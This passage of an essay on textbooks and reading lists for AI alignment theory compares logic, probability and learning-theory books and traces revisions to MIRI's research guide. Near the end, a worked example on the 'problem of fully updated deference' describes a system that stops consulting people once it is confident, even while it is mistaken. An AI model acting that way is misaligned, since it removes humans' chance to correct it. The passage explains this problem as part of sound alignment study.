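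If T contains only "yes" and "no" and f swaps them, this is Cantor's argument that a set always has more subsets than members. The program that does the opposite of what a halting-checker reports uses the same swap. In 1969 William Lawvere showed that many classical paradoxes and incompleteness theorems follow one such scheme.

Students who finish the exercises will have used analysis, topology, set theory, computability and logic without choosing a textbook for each in advance. One reader, however, used the exercises as a "textbook-list-by-proxy". The reader searched for the intermediate value theorem, found that it belonged to analysis, got an introductory analysis textbook, and did the same for other terms. The reader still asked for recommended reading, to avoid poor choices.

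### Tools a student has never heard of

Defenders of lists reply that students cannot look up a tool they don't know exists, which is one of Wentworth's reasons for preferring breadth. In the discussion under the *Study Guide*, a reader asked whether breadth was meant to increase one's "known unknowns", and the answer was yes.

The student who asked about trust between machines, for example, reached Löb's theorem only because they thought of treating trust as a matter of proof. Someone who had never met provability logic might have written about probabilities or track records instead, which could have been sensible but would not have led to the theorem. Similarly, nothing in the rules of the Prisoner's Dilemma suggests that a theorem about arithmetic could make two programs cooperate.

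The order of exercises in a problem set can give students hints that they wouldn't get from a research problem nobody has yet stated mathematically. One person who solved Garrabrant's exercises, for example, found it "highly suggestive" that the exercise on continuous functions came straight after the one on the intermediate value theorem.

Reading can also save people from bad ideas. One commenter on the *Study Guide* judged a textbook on algorithmic information theory by how embarrassed they felt about things they had said before reading it. The comment is a reasonable answer to Akash's worry about losing ideas, although people have to write down their naive ideas before they can use a textbook to correct them.

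Students who learn mathematics as they need it can ask other people, and increasingly AI systems, which tools exist. *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, a post from December 2024, predicted that theorists would soon be able to consult AI systems as they might consult outstanding doctoral students. A student could then describe a problem in ordinary words and ask which theorems apply. This considerably weakens the objection that these students won't know about the tools they need, but they still have to describe the right problem and be able to check the answer.

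Wentworth's history gives some support to both sides. He thinks people learn a subject better when they have a use for it in mind, but his own use was often not alignment. For example, he worked on financial markets, and that work later contributed to his theory of agents. A student who learned only what alignment seemed to require might have missed that work.

### What would decide between them

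Studying on demand wastes less time if researchers can usually tell from a problem which mathematics it will need, but broad preparation is worth more if the decisive tool usually comes from a field that looked irrelevant. Researchers could investigate this by checking, for each of the best results in alignment theory, whether the author learned the decisive tool before or after starting on the problem.

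Learning on demand may work better for facts than for skills. Someone who can already read proofs might be able to learn the statement of Löb's theorem in an afternoon. Learning to write proofs takes much longer, and a student who has put it off may not recognise when a problem needs a proof. Those who recommend learning on demand therefore need to say which skills to acquire first, as Akash did with the four subjects.

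A direct test would randomly assign students with similar preparation to spend a year on either a reading list or a research problem, then compare their work several years later. Comparing people who chose for themselves would be less informative, because those eager to start on a problem may differ in other ways from those who prefer textbooks.

The case for attempting research early is stronger for someone who is unsure whether they are suited to it. One reader of Wentworth's post, who had a bachelor's degree in AI, said he would study the fundamentals much more before trying research if he knew that it would work out. He proposed to spend eight weeks on the problem first. The reply was that eight weeks was rather short and 12 to 16 would probably be more appropriate.

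## Which books for logic, probability and learning theory

Students who learn mathematics only when a problem calls for it still have to pick a book. Soares, Kosoy and Wentworth recommend different books, largely because they want students to do different things with the mathematics.

### Muehlhauser's textbook thread

People often recommend the only book they have read on a subject. To avoid this, Luke Muehlhauser, who later led MIRI, asked LessWrong readers in *The best textbooks on every subject* (2011) to recommend a textbook only if they had read at least two others on the same subject and could explain why their choice was better. A popular LessWrong author had once recommended Bertrand Russell's *A History of Western Philosophy* to him. When Muehlhauser objected that rival histories were more accurate, the author admitted to having read little else in the field.

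By February 2017, *The Best Textbooks on Every Subject* contained about 50 recommendations. These are the most relevant to alignment theory:

| Subject | Recommended | Preferred to |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory logic | Lepore | Copi; Hurley; Smith |
| Probability | Feller | Ross; Koralov and Sinai |
| Probability | Grimmett and Stirzaker | Feller; Nelson |
| Measure theory | Stein and Shakarchi | Royden; Rudin |
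| Statistics | Kiefer | Hogg and Craig; Casella and Berger |
| Basic Bayesian statistics | Sivia and Skilling | Gelman; Bolstad; Robert |
| Advanced Bayesian statistics | Gelman | Jaynes; Bernardo |
| Machine learning | Bishop | Russell and Norvig; Thrun |
| Decision theory | Peterson | Resnik; Luce and Raiffa |

Each entry on the list is one person's opinion, and people who read several books on a subject tend to find the later ones clearer because they already know the material. The list has no entry for computability, provability logic, learning theory or bandits, and none of its contributors compared Durrett's book with another. Muehlhauser's own choice for logic, by Ernest Lepore, is mainly about translating English sentences into symbols, so it would not prepare anyone for Löb's theorem.

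Jaynes's book is on the list only because a reader ranked it below Gelman's *Bayesian Data Analysis*. Another reader ranked it below Feller's book in a later comment. Later commenters also ranked Brezis above Kreyszig for functional analysis and Awodey above Mac Lane for category theory, whereas Kosoy recommends Kreyszig and Mac Lane.

### Logic

Halmos's *Naive Set Theory* has 25 short chapters in about 100 pages, with few exercises. It starts with when two sets are equal and ends with infinite numbers. The reviewer in *Book Review* found it dense but not difficult. Students who only want to understand the notation in other books could read the first ten chapters and the one on countable sets.

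*Computability and Logic*, by George Boolos, John Burgess and Richard Jeffrey, is the most useful of the logic books for MIRI's kind of research. In the fifth edition (2007), chapters 1–8 cover what machines can compute, chapters 9–14 cover first-order logic, and chapters 15–18 lead to Gödel's theorems. Soares assigned these 18 chapters, and each ends with problems. *Mathematical Logic*, a set of reading notes unrelated to alignment, recommends an earlier edition by Boolos and Jeffrey for a broad view of the subject.

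Students at this level should be able to prove, for example, that no list of first-order axioms describes only the ordinary whole numbers. The proof starts with any list of axioms that are true of these numbers and adds a new symbol c, with the further axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. Any finite selection from the longer list is true of the ordinary numbers if c is large enough. By the compactness theorem, some structure satisfies the whole list, and it contains a number larger than every ordinary number. An agent that reasons in first-order logic about "all future days" therefore cannot rule out extra days that come after all the ordinary ones.

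Enderton's *A Mathematical Introduction to Logic* covers much of the same material as *Computability and Logic* with fuller proofs, and most of its exercises ask for proofs. Students who have finished the 18 chapters of *Computability and Logic* could use Enderton mainly for reference. *Model Theory*, by C. C. Chang and H. Jerome Keisler, is much harder. Soares assigned its first two chapters in 2014 but soon decided that an introductory logic textbook was an easier way to learn the same material.

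Boolos's *The Logic of Provability* (1993) is more specialised, and students should read it after *Computability and Logic*. Its fourth chapter introduces models that let students work out what programs like FairBot do without searching for proofs. We evaluate each statement at stages 0, 1, 2 and so on, counting □a as true at a stage if a is true at every earlier stage. Stage 0 has no earlier stages, so every □a is true there. A statement's actual truth value is the one it eventually settles on.

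FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only if it can prove something false, written □⊥. This is true at stage 0 and false at every later stage, so FairBot defects. When FairBot plays itself, p ↔ □p makes p true at stage 0, therefore also at stage 1, and so on, so both copies cooperate. Soares noted that provability logic lets us find the outcome for any two agents of this kind in quadratic time. Chapter 8 covers the fixed point theorem, which explains why definitions like p ↔ □p have a definite answer. Soares left that chapter to enthusiasts, but it is worth reading for anyone who wants to design new agents.

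Wentworth recommends Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) instead of a logic textbook. He knows of no substitute for it and thinks it gives readers better concepts for self-reflection and agency. Hofstadter assumes no mathematics and teaches partly through puzzles. In one, the reader starts with the string MI and may do any of the following:

- add U to a string that ends in I
- double everything after the M
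- replace III with U
- delete UU.

The task is to produce MU. Counting the I's shows that this is impossible, which trying more strings could never do. The starting string has one I, and the rules change the number of I's only by doubling it or subtracting three. The number is therefore never a multiple of three, so it can't reach zero, as MU requires. Readers learn how reasoning about a formal system differs from reasoning inside it, a distinction Gödel's theorem depends on, but they don't learn to write the proofs that MIRI's problems require.

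### How Jaynes and Durrett treat the same coin

Jaynes's *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* and Durrett's *Probability: Theory and Examples* are long books with similar titles but little overlap in content. Suppose a coin is either fair or comes up heads 80% of the time, and we give each hypothesis a prior probability of ½.

Heads is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as likely under the 0.8 hypothesis as under the fair one, so seeing heads raises the odds from 1 to 1.6, a probability of 1.6/2.6 = 0.615. Tails is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times as likely, so seeing tails instead lowers the odds to 0.4 and the probability to 0.286. Jaynes measures evidence in decibels, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. Heads adds about 2 decibels and tails subtracts about 4.

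Jaynes wants to explain why anyone should update in this way. In chapter 1, Jaynes, in *Probability Theory*, introduces an imaginary robot and asks what rules it should reason by. He requires it to represent plausibility by numbers, agree broadly with common sense, and reach the same answer by every valid route. Following the physicist Richard Cox, he then derives the rules of probability. The main steps are:

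1. The plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B once we know A. We can write it as F(x, y).
2. With three statements, we can start by combining A with B or by combining B with C. Both routes must give the same answer, so F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)).
3. If F is continuous and increasing, we can rescale the numbers so that F(x, y) = xy. This gives P(A and B) = P(A)P(B|A), where P(B|A) is the probability of B if A is true.
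4. "A and B" means the same as "B and A", so P(A)P(B|A) = P(B)P(A|B). Dividing by P(B) gives Bayes' theorem, the rule we used for the coin.

Durrett assumes the rules and studies what happens over many tosses. Before the first toss, the chance of heads is ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.65. The probability that the coin is biased will become 0.615 after heads or 0.286 after tails. The average of these, weighted by the chance of each result, is 0.65 × 0.615 + 0.35 × 0.286 = 0.5, which is the starting probability. At every later toss, the expected next value, given everything so far, also equals the present one. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Durrett proves that a martingale that stays between fixed limits converges with probability 1.

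The standard proof uses a trader who buys and sells a contract that pays £1 if the 0.8 hypothesis is true, and whose price always equals the current probability. The trader buys when the price is 40p or less and sells when it reaches 60p or more. Each completed trade earns at least 20p, and a purchase that is never sold loses at most 40p. But the price is a martingale, so the trader's expected profit is zero. The expected number of completed trades therefore can't be more than two, so the price can't keep moving between 40p and 60p for ever. The same argument works for any two prices, so the price must converge.

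A reasoner can converge on the wrong answer. Suppose the coin comes up heads 65% of the time, which neither hypothesis allows. Tails comes up less often than heads, but each tails is nearly twice as strong as evidence, so on average the evidence slightly favours the fair coin. After enough tosses, the reasoner becomes almost certain that the coin is fair. Theorists such as Kosoy worry about errors like this when the true environment is not among those the agent considers.

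Durrett's theorem concerns infinite sequences of tosses, and any particular sequence has probability zero, so he needs measure theory to state and prove it. He starts with a chapter on measure theory and writes for graduate students who already know analysis. Most exercises ask for proofs. Kosoy stresses chapters 4–6, which in the fifth edition (2019) cover martingales, Markov chains and long-run averages. In the fourth edition (2010) these are chapters 5–7, and chapter 4 covers random walks. Durrett offers a free PDF of the fifth edition on his website.

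Students who want to work on Kosoy's agenda need Durrett's book or an equivalent. An agent that learns as it acts chooses each action based on earlier results, so its rewards are not independent and the simplest laws of large numbers do not apply. If we subtract from each reward its expected value given the earlier results, the running total is a martingale. Over 10,000 rounds with rewards between 0 and 1, a standard bound shows that this total has at most about a 2% chance of ending more than 150 away from zero. Proofs about regret often use bounds of this kind.

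Jaynes is enough for most of the existing work on natural latents. For work on logical uncertainty, both Jaynes and Durrett are useful. Jaynes explains what probabilities are supposed to mean for a reasoner, and *Logical Induction* uses a trader much like Durrett's to show that its algorithm's probabilities converge.

### Objections to Jaynes

Wentworth thinks other books on Bayesian probability look sloppy compared with Jaynes's, though several mathematicians have found Jaynes careless. Wentworth recommends reading at least chapters 1–4 and chapter 20, which covers model comparison.

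They object first to his account of Cox's theorem. He never states the theorem precisely, and he adds assumptions during the proof, such as the continuity of F. Readers may conclude that a few common-sense requirements are enough to show that any reasoner must follow the rules of probability.

His remarks on infinity are worse. Felix Hausdorff proved that, apart from a countable set of points, we can divide the surface of a sphere into three pieces that are exact copies of one another, and that each piece is also an exact copy of the other two combined. Jaynes considered this a plain contradiction and wondered why mathematicians had published it. It would be a contradiction if the pieces had areas, because each would have to cover both a third and two-thirds of the sphere. Jaynes rejected measure theory partly because of this puzzle, but measure theory solves it by assigning areas only to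 some sets, which don't include these pieces.

Another dispute concerns how to express complete ignorance. If we know nothing about a length L, our probabilities shouldn't depend on whether we measure in metres or feet. This leads to a density proportional to 1/L, which gives the range from 1 to 10 the same weight as the range from 10 to 100. When we know neither the centre nor the width σ of a distribution, two versions of the same argument give different answers: 1/σ, called the right Haar measure, and 1/σ², called the left Haar measure. The usual choice is 1/σ. According to *Probability theory*, a chapter-by-chapter online review, Jaynes gets this case wrong and seems unaware of the distinction between the two measures.

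The reviewer also notes that Jaynes extends only propositional logic, which has "and", "or" and "not" but no "for all" or "there exists". Researchers are still working on extending probability to richer logics. The limitation matters for MIRI's work on logical uncertainty because its researchers wanted to assign probabilities to sentences of arithmetic that contain "for all" and "there exists".

*A Frequentist Does This, A Bayesian That* (Diaconis, 2004) is the most balanced assessment of Jaynes's book. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician and statistician at Stanford, had studied drafts of the book for more than 30 years. He said it was not mathematically sophisticated and left out the computational methods behind modern Bayesian statistics, such as the Gibbs sampler. It also breaks off abruptly in places, because Jaynes died in 1998 before finishing it. Diaconis still called it the best introduction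 to Bayesian statistics he knew. For the mathematics that Jaynes glosses over, he suggested Mark Schervish's *Theory of Statistics*.

Admirers reply that Jaynes did not need the missing mathematics. *Why Jaynes's book "The Logic of Science" is wonderful* (2015) credits the book with teaching its writer that simple equations and plain English can lead to far-reaching results. Baierlein (2004), in *Probability Theory*, said that Cox's book had transformed his view of probability and enriched his career as a physicist, and that Jaynes's could do the same for others. In a 1974 draft, Jaynes apologised to mathematicians and promised to use measure theory as soon as he found one real application that needed it.

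This reply has some force, because no one ever tosses a coin infinitely often. The trader makes at most two trades in expectation for any finite number of tosses, and we can prove this with ordinary sums. But someone who avoids infinite sequences has to carry error terms through every argument, and can't read most of the papers on Kosoy's list.

One mathematician on LessWrong would recommend Jaynes only to readers who could correct his paradoxes about infinity. That seems too strict for students who follow the lists, because the paradoxes are in chapter 15 and an appendix, which neither Soares nor Wentworth requires. Another user saw no reason a rigorous mathematician shouldn't hold the Bayesian view, and hoped it would spread until nobody identified it with Jaynes.

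Soares's and Wentworth's selections also leave out some of Jaynes's best material, including Chapter 11 on maximum entropy. This is the principle that we should choose the probabilities that assume the least beyond what we know. If we know only that a die averages 4.5 instead of a fair die's 3.5, the principle gives probabilities that rise steadily from 0.05 for a one to 0.35 for a six. The chapter is worth reading for students who plan to follow Wentworth into statistical mechanics. Diaconis warned that automatic rules like this can keep people from using what they know. When he raised this with Jaynes, Jaynes agreed that people should put in their knowledge first and use maximum entropy only to fill the gaps.

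Chapter 18 covers how firmly someone holds a probability. Suppose one person thinks every bias of a coin is equally likely, while another made the coin carefully and holds beliefs worth 1,000 earlier heads and 1,000 earlier tails. Both put the chance of heads at ½. After ten heads in a row, the first person puts it at 11/12 and the coin-maker at 1,010/2,010, or about 0.502.

Jaynes's *Probability Theory* scatters its exercises through the text and includes no solutions. A 1994 draft is free online, so students can try the early chapters before buying the book.

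### Other books on probability and statistics

Feller is a good compromise between Jaynes and Durrett. The first volume of *An Introduction to Probability Theory and Its Applications* is rigorous, but it avoids measure theory by considering only outcomes that we can list. The four chapters that Soares recommended cover sample spaces, conditional probability, the binomial and Poisson distributions, and expectation. Feller made fun of Bayesian arguments and Jaynes attacked him in return, so reading both gives both sides of the dispute. For practice, *Probability and Random Processes* by Geoffrey Grimmett and David Stirzaker may be better. It has a companion volume of more than 1,000 exercises with solutions, which is useful for studying alone.

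Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) shows how to reason about many variables at once. A full table of probabilities for 20 yes-or-no variables needs 1,048,575 numbers, but 160 are enough if the variables form a network where each depends directly on at most three others. Soares recommended the first five chapters. Wentworth calls Pearl's books canonical, but he is interested in causality, which students can't learn from the 1988 book alone. That book is mainly about inferences from what we observe, such as predicting a storm from a falling barometer. Students also need Pearl's later *Causality*, which covers what happens when we intervene, such as why pushing the barometer's needle down does not bring a storm.

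*Probabilistic Graphical Models*, by Daphne Koller and Nir Friedman, covers both topics in about 1,200 pages. Wentworth considers it needlessly long but complete. Soares assigned four of its chapters in 2014, before he switched to Pearl.

Wasserman's *All of Statistics* is a fast survey for people who know calculus and some linear algebra. Most of it covers frequentist methods, which Jaynes criticises at length. Suppose a coin comes up heads 8 times in 10. A frequentist might calculate that a fair coin would give at least 8 heads 5.5% of the time. With the two hypotheses above, Jaynes would calculate that the odds in favour of the 0.8 hypothesis are now 1.6⁸ × 0.4² = 6.9, which gives it a probability of 87%. Students who have read only Jaynes will find it hard to follow most published experiments, and Wasserman's book is a quick way to learn the methods they need.

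### Learning theory and information theory

*Understanding Machine Learning* (2014) is the best place to start on learning theory. Advanced undergraduates can follow it, each main chapter has exercises, and its authors offer a free PDF. Part I, which Kosoy stresses, extends the sample-size bounds for finite hypothesis classes to infinite ones.

Kosoy also picks out chapter 21, on learners that must make predictions while they are still learning. Suppose 1,000 advisers each predict every day whether it will rain, and one of them is always right. A learner follows the majority of the remaining advisers and drops any who are wrong. Each mistake the learner makes eliminates at least half of the remaining advisers, so it can make at most nine mistakes in total. Unlike the sample-size bounds, this result holds even if future days don't resemble past ones, which makes it more relevant to agents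 in a changing world.

*An Introduction to Computational Learning Theory* (1994), by Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani, is older and shorter, and focuses mainly on how much computing a learner needs. Kosoy stresses only the last chapter, on learning how a simple machine works by experimenting with it. Earlier chapters show that learning from random examples alone can be as hard as breaking a code. The last chapter shows that a learner can work out the machine efficiently if it can choose the inputs and gets a counterexample when its theory is wrong. The chapter then covers learners that cannot reset the machine between experiments, just as a real agent cannot restart the world.

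*Bandit Algorithms* (2020) is more advanced and also free online. It has eight parts, and Kosoy stresses those on ordinary bandits, bandits whose payoffs an adversary chooses, bandits where the learner has extra information about each choice, and problems beyond bandits, such as Markov decision processes. She does not stress Part I, but it includes a compact introduction to measure-theoretic probability and martingales, so a student interested only in bandits could read it and postpone Durrett.

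Wentworth names no book on learning theory. He doesn't know of a really good source for information theory, and he tells students to put down any book that makes them work through a lot of analysis. He uses *Elements of Information Theory* mainly for its chapters on betting and investment, while Kosoy stresses chapter 2, on entropy and related measures.

The coin shows how these topics fit together. Suppose a gambler can bet at even odds on a coin that comes up heads 80% of the time. Their money grows fastest in the long run if they bet 60% of it on heads each time. Heads then multiplies their money by 1.6 and tails multiplies it by 0.4. Each toss changes the odds in favour of the 0.8 hypothesis over a fair coin by the same factors. The money doubles about every 3.6 tosses in the long run. This growth rate is the relative entropy between the two hypotheses, which chapter 2 defines.

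### Which books are on more than one list

No mathematics textbook is on all three main lists. Russell and Norvig's AI textbook comes closest, but Wentworth says only that it appears to cover the same material as a course he took. Soares and Kosoy both list *Understanding Machine Learning*, Hindley's book on the lambda calculus and Hutter's *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Hutter published a gentler introduction with David Quarel and Elliot Catt in 2024. Soares and Wentworth both list Jaynes, Pearl and Sheldon Axler's *Linear Algebra Done Right*, though Wentworth knows Axler's book only by reputation. Apart from Russell and Norvig, the only book Kosoy and Wentworth both list is Cover and Thomas.

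Two of Soares's other choices, Peterson on decision theory and James Munkres on topology, were also picks in Muehlhauser's thread. The Goodreads page *Anna's votes on the list A Guide to MIRI’s Research* preserves an older version of Soares's selection, which already included Hindley, Axler and Munkres. Helm's 2013 course list included Halmos, Feller and *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

| Book and edition | Soares | Kosoy | Wentworth | Free copy |
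|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halmos (1960) | Yes | – | – | – |
| Boolos, Burgess and Jeffrey (5th, 2007) | 1–18 | – | – | – |
| Enderton (2nd, 2001) | Yes | – | – | – |
| Chang and Keisler (3rd, 1990) | 1–2, in 2014 only | – | – | – |
| Boolos, *The Logic of Provability* (1993) | 1–5; 6–9 optional | – | – | – |
| Hofstadter (1979) | – | – | All | – |
| Jaynes (2003) | 1–4 | – | At least 1–4 and 20 | 1994 draft |
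| Feller, volume 1 (3rd, 1968) | 1, 5, 6, 9 | – | – | – |
| Durrett (5th, 2019) | – | 4–6 | – | Yes |
| Pearl (1988) | 1–5 | – | "Pearl's books" | – |
| Koller and Friedman (2009) | 3–5 and 9, in 2014 only | – | Yes, but too long | – |
| Wasserman (2004) | Yes | – | – | – |
| Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) | Yes | Part I, 21 | – | Yes |
| Kearns and Vazirani (1994) | – | 8 | – | – |
| Lattimore and Szepesvári (2020) | – | Parts II, III, V, VIII | – | Yes |
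| Cover and Thomas (2nd, 2006) | – | 2 | For reference | – |
| Russell and Norvig (4th, 2020) | Yes | 17 | In passing | – |
| Hindley and Seldin (2008) | Optional | Yes | – | – |
| Hutter (2005) | Optional | Yes | – | – |
| Axler (4th, 2024) | Optional | – | By reputation | Yes |

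## Which recommendations lasted as research changed

Halmos's *Naive Set Theory* was 53 years old when Helm put it on MIRI's first list, and it is still in Soares's guide. But the papers on logical uncertainty that the guide recommends were out of date within two years. MIRI's lists are the best place to study how long recommendations lasted, because they go back to January 2013 and MIRI's staff explained many of the changes.

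### Helm's 22 courses

*Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* lists 22 courses. About half are in mathematics, most of the others are in computing, and two are about the human mind. Helm chose several of the computing courses by guessing how people would build advanced AI.

Helm hoped that programmers would write the first self-modifying AIs in functional languages such as Haskell, where a function's result depends only on its inputs. In other languages, a function might add 1 to a stored number each time it runs, so that it returns 1 on the first call and 2 on the second. Anyone proving something about the program then has to track the stored number too. Helm wanted students to learn functional programming first and later take a course on using a computer to check that code matches its specification.

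One programmer objected that the distinction between functional and other languages was not real. He thought a language's simplicity and the quality of its type system (the rules that stop a program from mixing up different kinds of data) mattered more for proofs. Deep learning has made this dispute less important because a neural network's behavior depends on billions of learned numbers. Developers now write the training code mostly in Python, and proving that this code meets its specification would not show how the trained network will behave.

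Helm also recommended parallel computing, because he expected the first true AIs to use inefficient algorithms and need as much processing power as possible. This was a good prediction, since companies now train large models on thousands of processors. But theorists can prove theorems about agents without knowing how to coordinate processors. They have also mostly managed without quantum computing, which Helm included because it describes what machines in our universe could compute efficiently.

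Another of his courses was model theory, the study of which structures satisfy a given set of axioms. Helm joked that whoever overcame the logical obstacles to self-improving AI would have used it. He mentioned deep learning only in his closing line, where he told readers to look into it along with formal epistemology, game theory and decision theory. Formal epistemology turns philosophical questions about knowledge into mathematics, which was the work MIRI most needed. Helm's colleague explained that they had found no standard course or textbook on formal epistemology that they could strongly recommend.

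A reader objected that the courses left out game theory, social choice and mechanism design, although an AI would have to deal with other agents and perhaps combine many people's preferences. Combining preferences can be hard even with three people and three plans. If the people rank the plans ABC, BCA and CAB, then two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever plan they choose, a majority would prefer another. Soares later included a game theory textbook and a proposal by Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord to treat candidate utility functions as voters in a parliament.

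Another commenter wanted to replace one or more of the computing courses with cryptography, arguing that provable security was the closest thing to provably safe AI and that students could see how far it had progressed after thousands of mathematician-years of work. MIRI never added cryptography, but Kosoy made much the same comparison ten years later.

### What Soares changed

When Soares replaced the list in November 2014, a reader asked why he had cut so much computer science. He answered that the two lists had different aims. Helm had chosen subjects that seemed useful or somewhat relevant, before MIRI turned to specific technical questions. Soares listed as prerequisites only what readers needed to understand MIRI's active research.

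| Subject | 2013 course list | Guide, November 2014 | Guide, last version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set theory, logic, computability, probability | Courses | Basics | Basics |
| Discrete mathematics, linear algebra, category theory, program verification | Courses | Other tools | Other tools |
| Type theory, topology | – | Other tools | Other tools |
| Machine learning, artificial intelligence | Courses | – | Basics |
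| Statistics | Course on Bayesian methods | – | Basics |
| Model theory | Course | Two textbook chapters | Introductory logic textbook instead |
| Game theory | Closing line | With decision theory | With decision theory |
| Functional programming, numerical analysis, quantum and parallel computing | Courses | – | – |
| Cognitive science, heuristics and biases | Courses | – | – |

The recommended mathematics hardly changed, but machine learning and AI disappeared from the guide in 2014 and later returned as basic subjects. Their return fits MIRI's research, since MIRI adopted a second agenda, on machine learning, in 2016. A student who dropped machine learning in 2014 because the guide omitted it would have had to catch up two years later.

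Soares also rearranged the research problems. In 2014 he began with corrigibility, followed by tiling agents, logical uncertainty, decision theory, value learning and naturalized induction. In the last version, realistic world-models come first and corrigibility is second from last. This is the same order as MIRI's technical agenda in Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, which covers reliable reasoning first, then tolerance of errors, then the specification of values. Corrigibility may have come first in 2014 because the paper on it was the first MIRI had released in support of the agenda, as MIRI noted when it announced the guide, so the later move probably does not mean that MIRI had lost interest in the subject.

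Two of the problems changed names. "Tiling" became "Vingean reflection." An agent tiles if it builds a successor much like itself, which builds another, and so on, like tiles across a floor. The new name is better because MIRI cared most about successors more intelligent than the original agent. Naturalized induction, the problem of learning about a universe that contains the learner, had only one entry in 2014, a series of posts by Rob Bensinger. It later broadened into "realistic world-models," and its list gained de Blanc's paper on agents whose theories change, which Soares had first listed under value learning.

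Soares kept every paper and post he had listed under the six problems in 2014. He mostly added new introductions and told readers which older works they could now skip. For example, he said the posts where Wei Dai and Vladimir Slepnev first set out updateless decision theory, MIRI's preferred theory at the time, were now mainly of historical interest. The fact that a paper stayed in the guide is therefore weak evidence that it is still worth reading.

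### Exchanged books and notices

In March 2019 a MIRI staff member listed the only major changes to MIRI's recommendations since mid-2015. MIRI had replaced Koller and Friedman's *Probabilistic Graphical Models* with Pearl's book, and Kenneth Rosen's *Discrete Mathematics and Its Applications* with *Mathematics for Computer Science* by Eric Lehman and co-authors, which a LessWrong reader had suggested in a July 2017 review. It had added Wasserman on statistics, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David on machine learning, and its own machine learning agenda. Among the books about its mission, it had added *Inadequate Equilibria* and removed an anthology on global catastrophic risks.

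None of these changes added a paper on any of the six problems. The staff member accepted that the guide was missing a lot of new material, and MIRI responded with a notice instead of a revision. It was one of three that sent readers elsewhere:

- September 2016: readers interested in machine learning should consult the second agenda.
- March 2019: programmers could apply to work as MIRI engineers without knowing its research, and people interested in theory should start with *Embedded Agency* and the *Alignment Research Field Guide*.
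- June 2022: MIRI was hiring less and had stopped its workshops for programmers. It referred people with further questions to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a separate organisation, or to LessWrong.

The advice on how to join MIRI became outdated even faster than the papers. Soares told readers that the fastest way to contribute was to solve an open problem on a forum for agent foundations. By 2019, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum had replaced that forum.

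### Logical uncertainty after 2016

In 2014 Soares wrote that nobody yet had a formal understanding of reasoning under logical uncertainty. The last version of the guide still has nearly the same sentence. It has a new introduction but lists the same four papers, by Gaifman, Hutter, Demski and Christiano and their co-authors. It omits *Logical Induction*, which Garrabrant and colleagues wrote at MIRI in 2016, although Kosoy's list includes it.

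Garrabrant and colleagues treated probabilities as prices in a market for contracts that each pay £1 if a particular mathematical statement turns out to be true. The market passes their test if no trader using an efficient program can make unlimited profits from a limited stake.

Suppose that each day a market must price a new contract that pays £1 if some distant digit of pi is 7, before anyone has had time to calculate the digit. If no quick method predicts these digits, about one contract in ten will pay out. If the market always charged 8p, a trader could buy every contract and gain 2p on each on average, or £200 from 10,000 contracts, and continue for ever. If it always charged 12p, the trader could gain as much by selling. The market's prices must therefore approach 10p to pass the test. Once someone calculates a digit, the price of that contract moves to £1 or to zero.

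The paper includes an algorithm that passes this test, though it is far too slow to use. As Kosoy objected, the guarantee applies only in the long run, so a market could have absurd prices for the first billion days and still pass.

This seems to count as a formal theory, though an incomplete one. Soares's sentence was accurate in 2014 but would now mislead a student, who could spend weeks on early proposals for assigning probabilities to logical sentences without learning about the best-known result. The preparation he recommended is still right, because readers of *Logical Induction* need logic, computability and probability. His example of the ball in the machine also still explains the problem well.

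The result influenced work on other problems too. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy point out that logical inductors can learn even when none of their hypotheses is completely true. Kosoy generalised this in *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models* (2017), which is on her list. For example, suppose every second bit in a sequence is 0, and a process too complicated for the learner to model produces the others. The learner has no correct hypothesis about the whole sequence, but it can still learn to predict the zeros. Infra-Bayesianism extends the idea from predicting to acting.

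### Other research that came after the guide

In September 2021 a LessWrong user asked whether the guide was enough for people who wanted to contribute to MIRI's newer research, such as Cartesian frames, finite factored sets and infra-Bayesianism. Garrabrant, who had devised the first two, replied that nobody had really updated the reading list since before he joined in 2015. He also partly rejected the question because he thought people should ask how agent foundations could help their own attempts to understand the problem.

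A **Cartesian frame** is a table with a row for each thing an agent could do, a column for each way the environment could be, and the resulting world in each cell. Suppose the rows are "take an umbrella" and "leave it", and the columns are "rain" and "no rain". The agent can make sure it stays dry by taking the umbrella, because both cells in that row are dry. It cannot make sure it gets wet, because it stays dry without the umbrella if there is no rain. Researchers can draw up several tables for the same world to compare different ways of dividing it into agent and environment.

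**Finite factored sets** are a way to work out which events come before others. Suppose we toss two coins and record whether they match. Garrabrant takes the coins as basic factors and defines a variable's history as the smallest set of factors that determines it. The first coin's history contains only that coin, while the history of the match contains both, so the first coin comes before the match. Two variables are independent for every possible bias of the coins exactly when their histories do not overlap. The first coin and the match are independent if the second coin is fair, but not if it usually lands heads.

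A student who had read Halmos and a few chapters of Jaynes could follow both examples. Cartesian frames also draw on category theory, which Soares listed as an optional tool. So the books on the list prepared readers fairly well for research nobody had thought of when Soares chose them.

The guide's description of corrigibility is out of date. In January 2026 it still included Soares's remark that the field was "basically brand-new". When the staff member listed missing material in 2019, they recommended two articles on the website Arbital, one of them about the "problem of fully updated deference".

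The problem concerns systems that ask people for guidance because they are uncertain what people want. Suppose a plan is worth 10 if people would approve of it and −20 if they would not. The system can ask first, which subtracts 0.5, and drop the plan if they object. If it assigns approval a 60% probability, it asks, because going ahead has an expected value of −2 and asking has one of 5.5. At 99%, the values are 9.7 for going ahead and 9.4 for asking, so it stops asking. If its designers gave it a mistaken idea of approval that no evidence could correct, it would stop asking while still wrong. Students who read only the "paper or two" that Soares thought sufficient could miss this objection.

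### The revisions to Kosoy's list

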